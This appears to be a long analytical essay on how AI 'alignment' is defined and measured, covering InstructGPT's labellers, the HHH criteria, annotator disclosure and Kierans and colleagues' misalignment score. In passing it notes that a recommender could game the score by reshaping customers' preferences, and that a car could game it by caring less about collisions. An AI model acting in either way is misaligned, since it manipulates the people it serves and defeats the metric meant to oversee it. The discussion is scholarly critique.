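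Nineteen OpenAI labellers answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree. OpenAI had chosen its labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the two groups' preferences are not independent. During screening, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers that the researchers had already judged, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement.

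The labellers whom OpenAI screened and used for training data agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening and kept out of the training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high for such a complex task, and researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. But to save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data rarely shows which answers people disagreed about.

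Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, give or take 3 points. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The separate group of labellers favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of the people who trained it.

The paper's abstract describes this as aligning models with their users' intent, but the answers were judged by labellers, not users. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees only a prompt may misread what its writer intended. The standard also changed between training, when labellers put helpfulness to the user first, and the final evaluations, when they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

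With these details, the claim becomes roughly that contractors whom OpenAI hired and told to put truth and harmlessness first preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, on mostly English prompts from Playground customers. This is much less catchy than "aligned with user intent", but it is indexed, and a reader can see what would make it false.

### Alignment as overlap between rankings

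A few months earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, had also defined alignment in a way that requires saying whom an agent is aligned with. In an appendix, Askell, Bai and colleagues consider two agents, A and B, who each rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. A is aligned with B to the degree that their rankings overlap. A is maximally aligned with B if A has completely taken on B's desires, so that A's only desire is to see B's satisfied. Unlike Christiano's definition, this one makes alignment a matter of degree, but under both, A may still fail B through mistaken beliefs or lack of ability.

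Suppose the file assistant could delete the backups immediately, delete them after a second confirmation, or leave them alone. The user ranks the outcomes in that order. The company ranks deletion after confirmation first, leaving the backups alone second and immediate deletion last. If the assistant shares the user's ranking, it agrees with the user on all three pairs of outcomes. It agrees with the company on only one, because the assistant and the company both prefer deletion after confirmation to leaving the backups alone. Measured by the share of pairs on which the rankings agree, the assistant's alignment is 1 with the user and 1/3 with the company. If only the top choice counted, its alignment with the company would be 0.

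Askell and colleagues don't choose between such formulas. They call their account vague and list six questions that it leaves open:

- Which rankings matter most, such as those based on preferences, idealised preferences, wellbeing or ethics?
- How far are these rankings objective or subjective?
- Which agents should the AI be aligned to (users, developers, humanity)?
- How should it combine the rankings of several agents?
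- What exactly does "overlap" mean?
- Given the other answers, how many different agents would count as maximally aligned?

They hope progress won't require certainty about any of these, but warn that developers may implicitly assume answers when they train a system.

The appendix then connects this definition to the paper's better-known one, that an aligned assistant is "helpful, honest, and harmless". It defines each word relative to a particular group of people. A helpful assistant always tries to act in the group's best interests, an honest one always tries to give them accurate information and not to deceive them, and a harmless one always tries not to do anything that harms them. Askell and colleagues think an assistant that did all this would probably be highly aligned with the group, because it would act in their interests, including their interest in not being harmed or misled.

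This argument moves from what people want to what is in their interests, and the two differed for the user who ordered the accounts deleted. An assistant could be very helpful in this sense and still rank outcomes differently from the user. The first open question covers this difference but doesn't resolve it.

The appendix is clearer about conflicts between people. If somebody asks for help building a bomb to use on others, the assistant can't help them without harming those others. Askell and colleagues conclude that an AI very probably can't be maximally aligned with any two humans. They say it is important to know whom the assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless towards, because that also determines whom it isn't fully aligned with.

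None of this is in the definition at the front of the paper. That definition calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues chose the three words partly because they are "simple and memorable". They add that the words are at least somewhat subjective and that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. But people remembered the three words better than the warning or the appendix. When Ouyang and colleagues borrowed the criteria, they cited only the short version, although they specified their own reference group elsewhere.

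*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) later reviewed the public documentation for six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. The developers of all six had adopted some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as their objectives. For half of the families, the documents didn't state who had chosen these objectives, and Chalkidis suggests that Askell and colleagues had become an "undeclared authority" for the whole industry. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2, for example, says that training brings the model into harmony with human values, making it helpful, honest and harmless, but doesn't say towards whom. By the appendix's reasoning, no model could be fully aligned with all humans.

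### Two questions about an empty signifier

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, explain why such statements meet so little resistance, using a term from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. A signifier is a word or symbol, as distinct from what it stands for. Laclau distinguished floating signifiers, whose meaning shifts with context, from empty ones, which have no fixed meaning and are politically powerful for that reason. A slogan like "change" can unite voters who want lower taxes with voters who want better-funded hospitals. *User-Centered-Design as an Empty Signifier in the Context of Developing Digital Applications* (2025), which applies the idea to another popular phrase, adds that an empty signifier sets such conflicts aside without resolving them.

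Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" works in much the same way. Almost nobody objects to AI that is aligned with human values, because the phrase doesn't commit anyone to particular values. But a developer can't leave the values unspecified when training a model, because collecting the data requires deciding which behaviours count and hiring people to judge them. The data therefore reflects particular people's decisions, even if the developer describes the model only as "aligned".

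They ask developers to describe those decisions by stating whether the dataset has broad dimensions (which answer is better?) or specific ones (which answer is more honest?). They also ask whether its definitions are prescriptive, with detailed guidelines that impose a single interpretation, or descriptive, with each annotator free to interpret the words. This second distinction comes from work by Röttger and colleagues on data about subjective matters like hate speech. A platform that enforces a policy wants its annotators to share one definition of hate speech, while a researcher who studies how people perceive it wants annotators to use their own.

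The two questions give four combinations, and Kirk and colleagues find existing datasets for each:

- **Broad and prescriptive:** for its work on summarisation, OpenAI asked labellers which summary was best, but explained in detail what makes a summary good.
- **Specific and prescriptive:** for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI chose helpfulness as the key trait and gave contractors a video and detailed instructions so that they would judge consistently.
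- **Broad and descriptive:** LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare answers from different models and say which is better, with no definition of "better".
- **Specific and descriptive:** Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness names the traits, but for the most part let crowdworkers interpret them as they saw fit.

The choice of definitions determines what a disagreement between annotators means. In a prescriptive dataset it is an error or a sign that the guidelines are unclear, but in a descriptive one it may be what the researchers want to study. Kirk and colleagues found that one early OpenAI paper called the evaluation of summaries subjective and, on the same page, referred to the resulting disagreement as "noise".

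Some traits need no definition. Kirk and colleagues quote a 1745 Polish dictionary whose entry for "horse" says that everyone can see what a horse is. Annotators can judge the length of an answer without a definition, but not its harmlessness.

Kirk and colleagues don't recommend any of the four combinations. They want developers to work out their "coordinates" and report them. A broad and descriptive dataset may look the most democratic, for example, but the people who contribute to it are often a few American crowdworkers or a self-selected crowd of internet enthusiasts. They praise Ouyang and colleagues for setting out the roles of the researchers, the labellers and OpenAI. They criticise Anthropic's 2022 data for leaving the interpretation to crowdworkers while making no provision for who those crowdworkers were. (The accompanying paper did describe them as a group. According to Chalkidis,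 they were all based in the US and 68 per cent were white.)

The coordinates help a reader work out whose name is missing, but they don't identify anyone. "Specific and descriptive" would fit forty annotators in Ohio as well as forty in Lagos. With a prescriptive dataset, the reader mainly needs to know who wrote the guidelines, because the annotators are applying someone else's judgment. With a descriptive one, the annotators' identities matter much more. For InstructGPT, the reader needs to know both, because its labellers had detailed instructions and were also told to use their best judgment.

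### Competence, transience and audience

In *Scopes of Alignment*, Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM (2025) accept that "alignment" is an empty signifier and propose three qualifiers, which they call scopes, to give it meaning.

*Competence* is the knowledge, skills or behaviours the developer is trying to instil. *Transience* is how far the alignment depends on time and context. Semantic alignment applies everywhere, like a rule against stealing, while episodic alignment applies only in a certain setting, like an employer's rule that staff need a manager's approval before booking flights. The file company's second confirmation would also be episodic. *Audience* is the size of the group, which can be one person (dyadic), a small group, a community (public) or everybody (mass).

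Varshney and colleagues say that most of the literature deals with mass semantic alignment for behaviours, meaning one set of manners for everyone in every situation. They think a model for everyone would have to draw on the full diversity of human culture, and they know of no effective way to collect that diversity.

Their main example is an imaginary AI system that supports mental health counselling in the United States and China. They suggest that in the US it would need to be good at empathic conversation, personalise its strategies, adapt to each person and to new practices, and serve individuals in private. In China it might favour solutions that involve the family and community, keep to established practice, and produce advice that relatives or local health groups could also use. The same software could therefore suit one country and be badly misaligned in the other.

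The example shows why a claim needs to name an audience, but it is less convincing about which audience to name. Varshney and colleagues offer no evidence for these national contrasts, and a patient in China who doesn't want relatives to see the advice would have good reason to object. Their scale also measures the size of the audience, not who is in it. "Public" alignment in a Chinese city could follow the wishes of the patients, the clinics or the health authorities. The scope of competence counts a counselling model's lack of medical knowledge as poor alignment, which Christiano's definition does not.

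Varshney and colleagues leave open how to choose a scope, though they suggest narrowing it until few conflicts of value remain. A narrower scope makes training easier, but the model may still affect people outside it. If the file company narrows the scope to its own rules, the specification no longer includes its dispute with the user, but the user is still just as annoyed.

### What datasets and model reports disclose

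Public research datasets have become much better at describing their annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents the Community Alignment dataset, which contains the preferences of 3,603 people living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The instructions were descriptive, asking annotators to judge by their own opinions instead of an external rubric, and encouraged them to talk to the model about something related to their values. Contributions were uneven. Half of the annotators completed 26 conversations or fewer, and the most active completed 249.

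The instructions borrowed some of their wording from PRISM, an earlier dataset from a project that began at the University of Oxford. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), PRISM's developers recruited online workers from 33 under-represented countries. HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, but a later update added the individual annotations. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) welcomes this change and urges developers to choose annotators deliberately so that they reflect the target population.

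Later papers still misreport some details. *Reflections and New Directions* gives the Community Alignment dataset 15,000 participants, about four times the number of annotators in the dataset's own paper. Chalkidis writes that 53 per cent of InstructGPT's labellers were based in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the US, but in the original survey 53 per cent gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 17 per cent gave their nationality as American. The survey's published answers also have no "South Asian" category, so some of the Bangladeshi labellers probably chose "Southeast Asian".

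Reports on commercial models, by contrast, have become less detailed. Chalkidis found fairly detailed accounts of how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta collected human preferences in 2022 and 2023, and little or nothing in most later documents. After InstructGPT, OpenAI gave no information about who its labellers were. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic says it works with several data platforms, which recruit and manage the workers. Google's Gemma reports and Alibaba's Qwen reports don't describe how the companies chose annotators.

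Secrecy is one possible reason, but Chalkidis considers others more important. Developers are now more interested in reporting new capabilities, and they may have little new to say about human feedback. They also rely increasingly on models to generate and judge training data. When a model does the judging, the relevant people are those who wrote the principles it applies and those who trained it, and a table of labellers' ages and nationalities wouldn't cover them.

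*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Three of these concern human-generated training data: its source, the instructions given to the workers, and the workers' pay, protections and location. These three are among 34 indicators about the resources that go into a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored 3 or less out of 34, and Mistral and Midjourney scored 0. The only one of the 34 that most companies clearly met was naming who supplies their computing power.

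The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may be because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, but the low scores in 2025 don't depend on the comparison with 2024. IBM earned all 34 points, so a company can disclose this information. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found such companies considerably more open in general.

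*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the technique, lists "Who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions, although most of the answer for InstructGPT had been public since 2022.

### From the judges to the model's behaviour

Even a good report of whose judgments a developer collected, and about which traits, doesn't establish that those judgments were real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without having an opinion, or made one up on the spot. In two feedback datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and biased in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and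 average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such filtering changes who the judges are, so a report that describes everyone a company hired may not describe the people whose judgments the company kept.

Models trained on the same people's judgments can also differ. A reward model is built from an ordinary language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models favoured systematically different values, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues had already written in 2022 that a model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model and the training method as well as the feedback.

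The labellers' backgrounds may therefore be a poor guide to a model's opinions. Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. Most of the InstructGPT labellers who answered the survey were well educated, but few were American. Several things could explain the mismatch, including the researchers' instructions, the screening of labellers for agreement with the researchers and the text used in earlier training, and readers can't tell which from a table of nationalities.

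Predicting what a model will do in use from its training data is even harder. InstructGPT's labellers judged answers to prompts from a test page without seeing what the answers were for, and the researchers left out data from customers' finished products. The model usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Nobody could have predicted that from the labellers' ages, nationalities or 73 per cent agreement rate.

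*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that outsiders can't check whether commercial models behave as their developers' instructions to annotators specify, because companies keep that part of the work private. Full disclosure would only make the comparison possible. If the file company published its labelling guidelines and the names of everyone who had applied them, someone would still have to send the assistant urgent-sounding messages and count how often it skips the second confirmation.

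## A misalignment score for a named group and a named problem area

Askell and colleagues left open how to measure the overlap between two agents' rankings and how to combine the rankings of several agents. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula that does both. It scores, from 0 to 1, how misaligned a particular group is on a particular subject. In Carnap's terms, this changes "misaligned" from a concept used for sorting to one used for measuring.

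Kierans and colleagues open with the example of the AI that runs Facebook. People on the American right might call it misaligned because it subverts free speech, and people on the left because it amplifies disinformation. Shareholders mostly get what they want from it, and Russian propagandists who use the site may feel that they do too. Kierans and colleagues therefore ask with whom the system is aligned, and on what. They also think that understanding misaligned AI requires a way to describe misaligned humans.

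The formula comes from research on public controversy. In 2017 Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan measured how contentious a topic is within a population by the share of people who disagree about it. In a talk, Dori-Hacohen (2022) showed how to adapt this model by replacing people's stances on a topic with agents' goals in a "problem area" and including AI systems in the population. The adapted model measures how likely two randomly selected agents are to hold conflicting goals. Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022) presented a first version at a workshop and left thorough verification for later. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) published the full paper, with simulations, in the alignment track of the AAAI conference.

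### The formula

The model has five ingredients:

- **Agents** are the members of the group, which can be people, AI systems or organisations.
- **Problem areas** are subjects on which agents may want different things, such as grocery shopping.
- **Goals** are what the agents want in each area. An agent has at most one goal per area, and an agent with no goal there conflicts with nobody.
- **Conflict values** run from 0, for two goals that are fully compatible, to 1, for two that exclude each other.
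- **Weights** represent how much each agent cares about each area.

For a group of n agents and a single problem area, the score is

misalignment = sum of [conflict × √(weight₁ × weight₂)] ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

The sum covers every ordered pair of different agents, and there are n × (n − 1) such pairs. If all the weights are 1 and every pair of goals is either compatible or mutually exclusive, the score is the chance that two randomly drawn agents hold conflicting goals. Lower weights reduce the score, so in general it is that chance scaled by how much the agents care. The overall score for several areas is the unweighted average of the area scores.

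The square root gives the geometric mean of the two weights, which stays low when either weight is low. With weights of 1 and 0.04, the ordinary average is 0.52 but the geometric mean is 0.2. Kierans and colleagues chose the geometric mean partly to reduce the effect of a subject that matters a lot to one agent and very little to the other.

The score replaces the principal in the four-place formula for "aligned" with a group, uses each agent's own goal as the standard, and partly replaces the distribution with a problem area. The AI system is a member of the group rather than a separate term, and the score also counts conflicts between the other members.

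### A customer, a retailer and a recommender

Kierans and colleagues apply the formula to a large retailer whose app recommends products. A customer uses the app to order groceries for collection, and its suggestions of familiar items save time. Late one night the app leads the same customer to buy clearance holiday goods, which the customer regrets and returns for a refund. The three agents have these goals and weights:

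| | Food | Weight | Household goods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Convenience at a low price | 0.8 | Avoid impulse buying | 0.6 |
| **Retailer** | Increase net profits | 0.9 | Move inventory | 0.7 |
| **Recommender** | Maximise checkout value | 1.0 | Maximise checkout value | 1.0 |

For food, every pair of goals has a conflict value of 0.1. For household goods, the value is 0.5 between customer and retailer, 0.9 between customer and recommender, and 0.3 between retailer and recommender. Multiplying each conflict value by the geometric mean of the two weights gives:

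| Pair | Food | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251 |
| **Sum** | **0.269** | **1.272** |

There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to draw two of the three agents in order. Drawing the customer and then the retailer is one of them, and drawing the retailer and then the customer is another, so each pair counts twice:

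- Food: 2 × 0.269 ÷ 6 = 0.09
- Household goods: 2 × 1.272 ÷ 6 = 0.42
- Overall, before rounding the two area scores: (0.0897 + 0.4241) ÷ 2 = 0.26

The doubling is easy to miss because the paper prints each conflict value only once. Adding the printed values and dividing by six gives half the correct score.

Now take the retailer out of the group. Only one pair remains, and it counts twice out of two possible draws, so the score for each area is simply that pair's entry in the table. The household score rises from 0.42 to 0.70 and the overall score from 0.26 to 0.39, although the app still makes the same recommendations to the same customer. The other two pairs give different results again:

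| Group | Food | Household goods | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Customer and retailer | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The recommender's misalignment score therefore depends on which group is being scored. A retailer could truthfully quote 0.17 and a consumer organization 0.39, and they would contradict each other only if both left out the group. The 0.20 is for the conflict between shop and shopper and doesn't involve the recommender, but that conflict is also part of the 0.26.

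### Simulated groups and a self-driving car

In one set of simulations, Kierans and colleagues applied the formula to agents that were each randomly assigned one of k mutually exclusive goals, with all weights at their maximum. As the number of agents grew, the score approached (k − 1)/k, which is 1/2 for two goals, 2/3 for three and 4/5 for five. This is about the probability that two agents drawn at random from a large, evenly split group have different goals.

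When n agents split evenly among k goals, the exact score is n(k − 1) / [k(n − 1)]. Kierans and colleagues call (k − 1)/k an upper bound, but by this formula small groups exceed it. With two goals, the bound is 0.5, but two agents with opposite goals score 1, four agents split evenly score 0.67, and a hundred split evenly score 0.505. The score falls as one goal becomes more popular, so a large group split 90 to 10 scores about 0.18.

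These results confirm that the formula behaves sensibly, but they follow from its definition and could be worked out by hand. They can't show that a higher score goes with more of what people would call misalignment in a real group.

The second case study, which is closer to a real system, uses CARLA, a driving simulator with a public challenge. In one of the challenge's scenarios, a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian. Kierans and colleagues use eight problem areas, one for each kind of event that the challenge penalises, such as hitting a pedestrian, running a red light or driving too slowly. They derive the car's weights for these areas from CARLA's penalties and estimate the pedestrian's. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian, while driving too slowly has a weight of 0.30 for the car and 0.01 for the pedestrian.

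Both agents want to avoid all eight events, but Kierans and colleagues assume that the two may still conflict over how to avoid an event, and they try different conflict values. With one car, one pedestrian and a conflict value of 1, the misalignment score for hitting the pedestrian is √(0.50 × 0.99) = 0.70, but the average over all eight events is 0.21.

The simulation has 1,000 agents and varies the share that are cars. The overall score peaks when half the agents are cars, but only at about 0.11, which seems oddly reassuring when every car is completely at odds with every pedestrian about how to avoid collisions. The peak is low partly because only about half of all pairs then consist of a car and a pedestrian. Kierans and colleagues point out that the score stays low for almost any mix because so many areas have low weights, and they confirm this by setting all the weights to their maximum,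 which raises the scores.

### Where the weights and conflict values come from

Nobody appears to have applied or extended the score since its publication, although the problem it addresses remains. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers from 2022 to 2025 on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators used each paper's title and abstract to label the behaviour it was trying to produce, and the most common label was "underspecified". The review also found that papers frequently failed to define the population whose judgments mattered. To calculate the score, researchers would at least have to choose a group and a problem area.

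The inputs may be an obstacle to using the score. The shopping weights and conflict values are illustrations, and Kierans and colleagues judge the resulting scores by whether they match intuition. Someone who puts the household conflict between customer and recommender at 0.5 rather than 0.9 will get a household score of 0.32 for the three agents rather than 0.42. The paper has no procedure for deciding between the two estimates. Kierans and colleagues suggest surveys of human values and research on the values that language models express as possible sources of data, but they accept that how to learn an agent's goals is still an open question.

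Weights may be easier to measure than conflict. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model ranked five kinds of stakeholder in business decisions. Stakeholders earned from five points for first place to one for last, and dividing by the total of 15 gave weights from 1/3 to 1/15. The experiment compared Meta's Llama with and without alignment training. The training significantly changed the weights of shareholders, customers and employees but left the model's priorities no closer to an even balance. Kierans and colleagues need to know which subjects each agent cares about rather than which people a model prioritises, but the same method could rank subjects.

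Rankings don't show whether one agent's 0.6 represents the same amount of caring as another's 0.7. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) addresses the related problem of how to weight people's consent by their stake in a decision, and insists on putting the stakes on a common scale first. It is hard to imagine a common scale for a customer's wish to avoid impulse buying and a retailer's wish to clear its shelves.

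The score also depends on how the weights are averaged. An earlier version of the car case used the ordinary average of the two weights and gave an overall score of 0.254, compared with 0.21 from the geometric mean. One of the pedestrian's weights also changed between the versions, but most of the difference comes from the averaging.

### Agents who count equally

The model treats conflict as symmetric, so the conflict value is the same from the customer's side as from the recommender's. That is reasonable if "conflict" means only that both goals can't be met, but the value doesn't reflect how much each side loses. The customer loses money and sleep, while the recommender loses a sale. A pedestrian who gets in a car's way and a car that runs over a pedestrian would also produce the same value, although the harm is far from equal. The weights don't correct this, because the formula multiplies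 them together and the result is the same whichever agent has the larger weight.

Kierans and colleagues also state that the model leaves out hierarchy and power and that every agent is equally likely to be drawn. This matters most for systems with many users. Suppose the shopping group contains 98 identical customers, one retailer and one recommender. Each customer has the same conflict with the recommender as before, but nearly every random draw now picks two customers, who agree with each other. The household score falls from 0.42 to 0.02. Counting only the pairs that include the recommender would give a score of 0.69, which seems much closer to what a customer would want to know.

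*Even More Deception* (2026) provides some evidence that a misalignment score should account for power. In its experiments, language models played a hidden-role game, and changing one player's objective did more damage when that player's role had more power. The effects were particularly strong for the Seer, who can check other players' identities. A score based on random pairs gives the Seer no more weight than an ordinary Villager.

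The same experiments bear on what I would consider the model's most serious departure from ordinary usage, its treatment of indifference.

If an agent gives an area zero weight, its conflicts with other agents there are scored as zero, however much the others care. Kierans and colleagues found this in their simulations and present it as a way to capture objectives that don't matter to some agents. But an AI that wants only paperclips may be indifferent to human survival, and it would then score 0 on that subject even though most people would call it badly misaligned. An agent can be bad for others without opposing them. In the game, Seers with an individualistic objective shared useful information in 37 per cent of their statements, compared with 45 per cent for malevolent Seers and 53 per cent for benevolent ones.

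In a milder example from the earlier version of the car case, Kierans and colleagues noticed that the car could lower its score by caring less about collisions with other vehicles, which would probably cause more collisions. They argued that this is not a failure of the model, because the pedestrian does care more about some events than others. Their argument is fair if the score only describes how two sets of priorities fit together, but the risk of more collisions is a good reason not to train a car to minimise the score.

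### Agreement and good outcomes

A recommender could also lower its misalignment score by changing the customer's preferences. If the customer comes to enjoy late-night bargains, the conflict value and the misalignment score both fall, even if the customer's savings do too. Kierans and colleagues state that their model doesn't address whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent.

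*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) uses a similar average over all pairs of agents to measure how much their beliefs differ about the location of a hidden target as they search a grid for it. The paper warns that this average captures only agreement, so it measures accuracy separately, as the probability the agents assign to the true location. Goals have no equivalent of the true location to check against, so it is harder to notice when a group has agreed on a bad goal.

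A group can also come to agree after its misalignment score has been calculated. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which a group of agents, all running on the same language model, chose between two opinions. At each step, one randomly selected agent was shown the opinions of all the others and then stated its own. Some groups moved away from the opinion they would naturally have settled on, though this depended on the model and the pair of opinions. If such a group ended in full agreement, its misalignment score would be 0. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their score is a snapshot and suggest recalculating it over time, which would show that opinions had moved but not whether the change was for the better.

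### The problem with the overall score

The shopping app's overall score of 0.26 is the average of 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods. An app that scored 0.26 in both areas would have the same overall score, as would one that scored 0 for groceries and 0.52 for household goods. The model requires a named problem area because alignment varies between areas, but averaging the scores removes that variation.

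Kierans and colleagues defend the average because it treats all areas equally and lets the agents' weights determine which ones matter. They also like that equal increases and decreases in different areas cancel out. In their simulations, groups with the same average level of conflict got similar scores however the conflict was distributed between areas, which they describe as a holistic view of misalignment. This cancelling is a problem for someone deciding whether to let the app send late-night offers, because good grocery suggestions can lower the average score without returning the money people spent on the offers.

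The average also depends on how finely the subject is divided. If the retailer splits food into dairy, bread and vegetables, each with a score of 0.09, there are four areas instead of two and the overall score falls from 0.26 to 0.17, even though nobody's goals have changed. Kierans and colleagues say that problem areas are easy to choose by intuition but hard to define rigorously, and they leave a better definition to future work. They also recommend splitting an area when one person has contradictory goals in it. For example, someone who wants a cookie but also wants to eat less sugar would have one goal about taste and another about sugar. The split makes the person fit the model, but it also adds an area to the average.

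The average also doesn't account for how often each area comes up. One customer may buy groceries every week and holiday decorations once a year, while another may shop late every night. Their experiences of the app are very different, but they get the same overall score because the model has no index for frequency. A pass rate over test scenarios has the same weakness unless the tester reports how common each scenario is.

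Farzulla's results give another reason to be wary of single numbers. The working paper combines alignment, stakes and missing information into one index of "friction" between agents, and tests whether the index predicts how much reward simulated agents lose through poor coordination. A model that kept the components separate predicted the losses better. The test was exploratory and used narrow stand-ins for alignment and missing information, so it doesn't refute Kierans and colleagues' score, which nobody has tested in this way. But it suggests that anyone who combines measurements should check what the combination adds.

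A developer could report that the customer and the recommender score 0.09 on food and 0.70 on household goods, and leave out the average of 0.39. This would take little extra work, because the area scores are needed to calculate the average. Reporting them separately would matter a good deal if the scores acquired legal force. Kierans and colleagues hope that policymakers could require new frontier models to reach certain alignment scores on a set of problem areas. If the requirement applied to the average, a developer could meet it by adding areas in which nobody disagrees. A separate requirement for each area would prevent this, if someone other than the developer chose the areas and the group.

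## Two proposals of 2026: who the principals are, and what is being aligned

Anyone who scores misalignment must first choose a group, and the most important choice is often between the people who run a system and everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of what it does to anyone else. They call it *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

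In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation but leaves it running. The system is directly aligned because it does what Mark wants. It isn't socially aligned, because it does great harm to people who never agreed to bear it. Economists call such harm an externality.

In another version of Korinek and Balwit's story, Mark is dismayed when he learns about the polarisation. The software and its effects are the same, but this time the system isn't directly aligned either, because Mark gave it a narrower goal than his real one. So an outsider who knows exactly what the recommender does can't tell whether it is directly aligned without knowing what Mark cares about.

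Social alignment requires knowing what society cares about, which is harder. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few reasonable-looking conditions, only a dictatorship is guaranteed to turn everyone's rankings into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore require only that a socially aligned system respect the rankings on which society generally agrees, and they call a system misaligned if it contradicts them.

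Suppose everyone at the file company would rather delete old backups after a check than delete them unchecked or keep them forever, but they disagree about which of the last two is worse. An assistant that could check and doesn't is socially misaligned within the company. If nobody is left who knows what the backups contain, a check is impossible, and the definition doesn't determine whether the assistant should delete the backups or keep them. Larger groups usually agree on less, so a claim of social alignment with humanity covers fewer choices than a claim of social alignment with one office.

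Korinek and Balwit point out that the operator in Christiano's definition may want something that harms other people. Their own "operator" is as unsettled as Christiano's H. They use the word for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and mention only in a footnote that these may be different parties. Either the file company or its user could be the operator, and the other would then be part of "society".

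Two papers from 2026 divide the question further. One is about who the principals are and what they can find out, and the other is about which part of an AI system people are trying to align, and with what.

### LaCroix's three axes

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, builds on a theory that Korinek and Balwit also use. Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal and whoever carries it out an agent. They study what goes wrong between the two, for example when shareholders hire a manager who would rather have a bigger office than a bigger profit. LaCroix, who also co-wrote the paper on glosslighting, treats a person as the principal and an AI system as the agent. Under his "structural definition", a value alignment problem can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and at least one of two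 conditions holds:

- The system's objective function, which is the formula it optimises, is misaligned with the principal's true objective.
- One of them lacks relevant information that the other has.

In the first condition, "misaligned" refers only to a mismatch between a formula and somebody's objective, which is close to how Russell first used the word.

LaCroix then describes three axes along which a system can be misaligned. The *objectives* axis is how well the formal objective captures what the principal wants. The *information* axis is how far people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The *principals* axis is how many different people have a stake in the system and how far their aims conflict. He calls the axes orthogonal, meaning that improving a system on one doesn't guarantee improving it on another.

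His main example is predictive policing, in which software helps police decide where to send patrols. The stated purpose is to reduce crime, but the software predicts where crime is likely to happen, which is a different task. Because nobody can observe future crimes, it learns from past arrests, which are a better record of where the police have been than of where crimes took place. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but the first has twice as many officers, who make twice as many arrests. The software will rate the first as riskier and send it more patrols, which will make more arrests for the next version to learn from.

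That is a failure of objectives, but LaCroix thinks it also leads to failures on the other axes. The arrest data don't show the past decisions that produced them, so developers, police and residents know very different things about the software. Residents of heavily patrolled areas are affected most by the software and have the least power to correct it.

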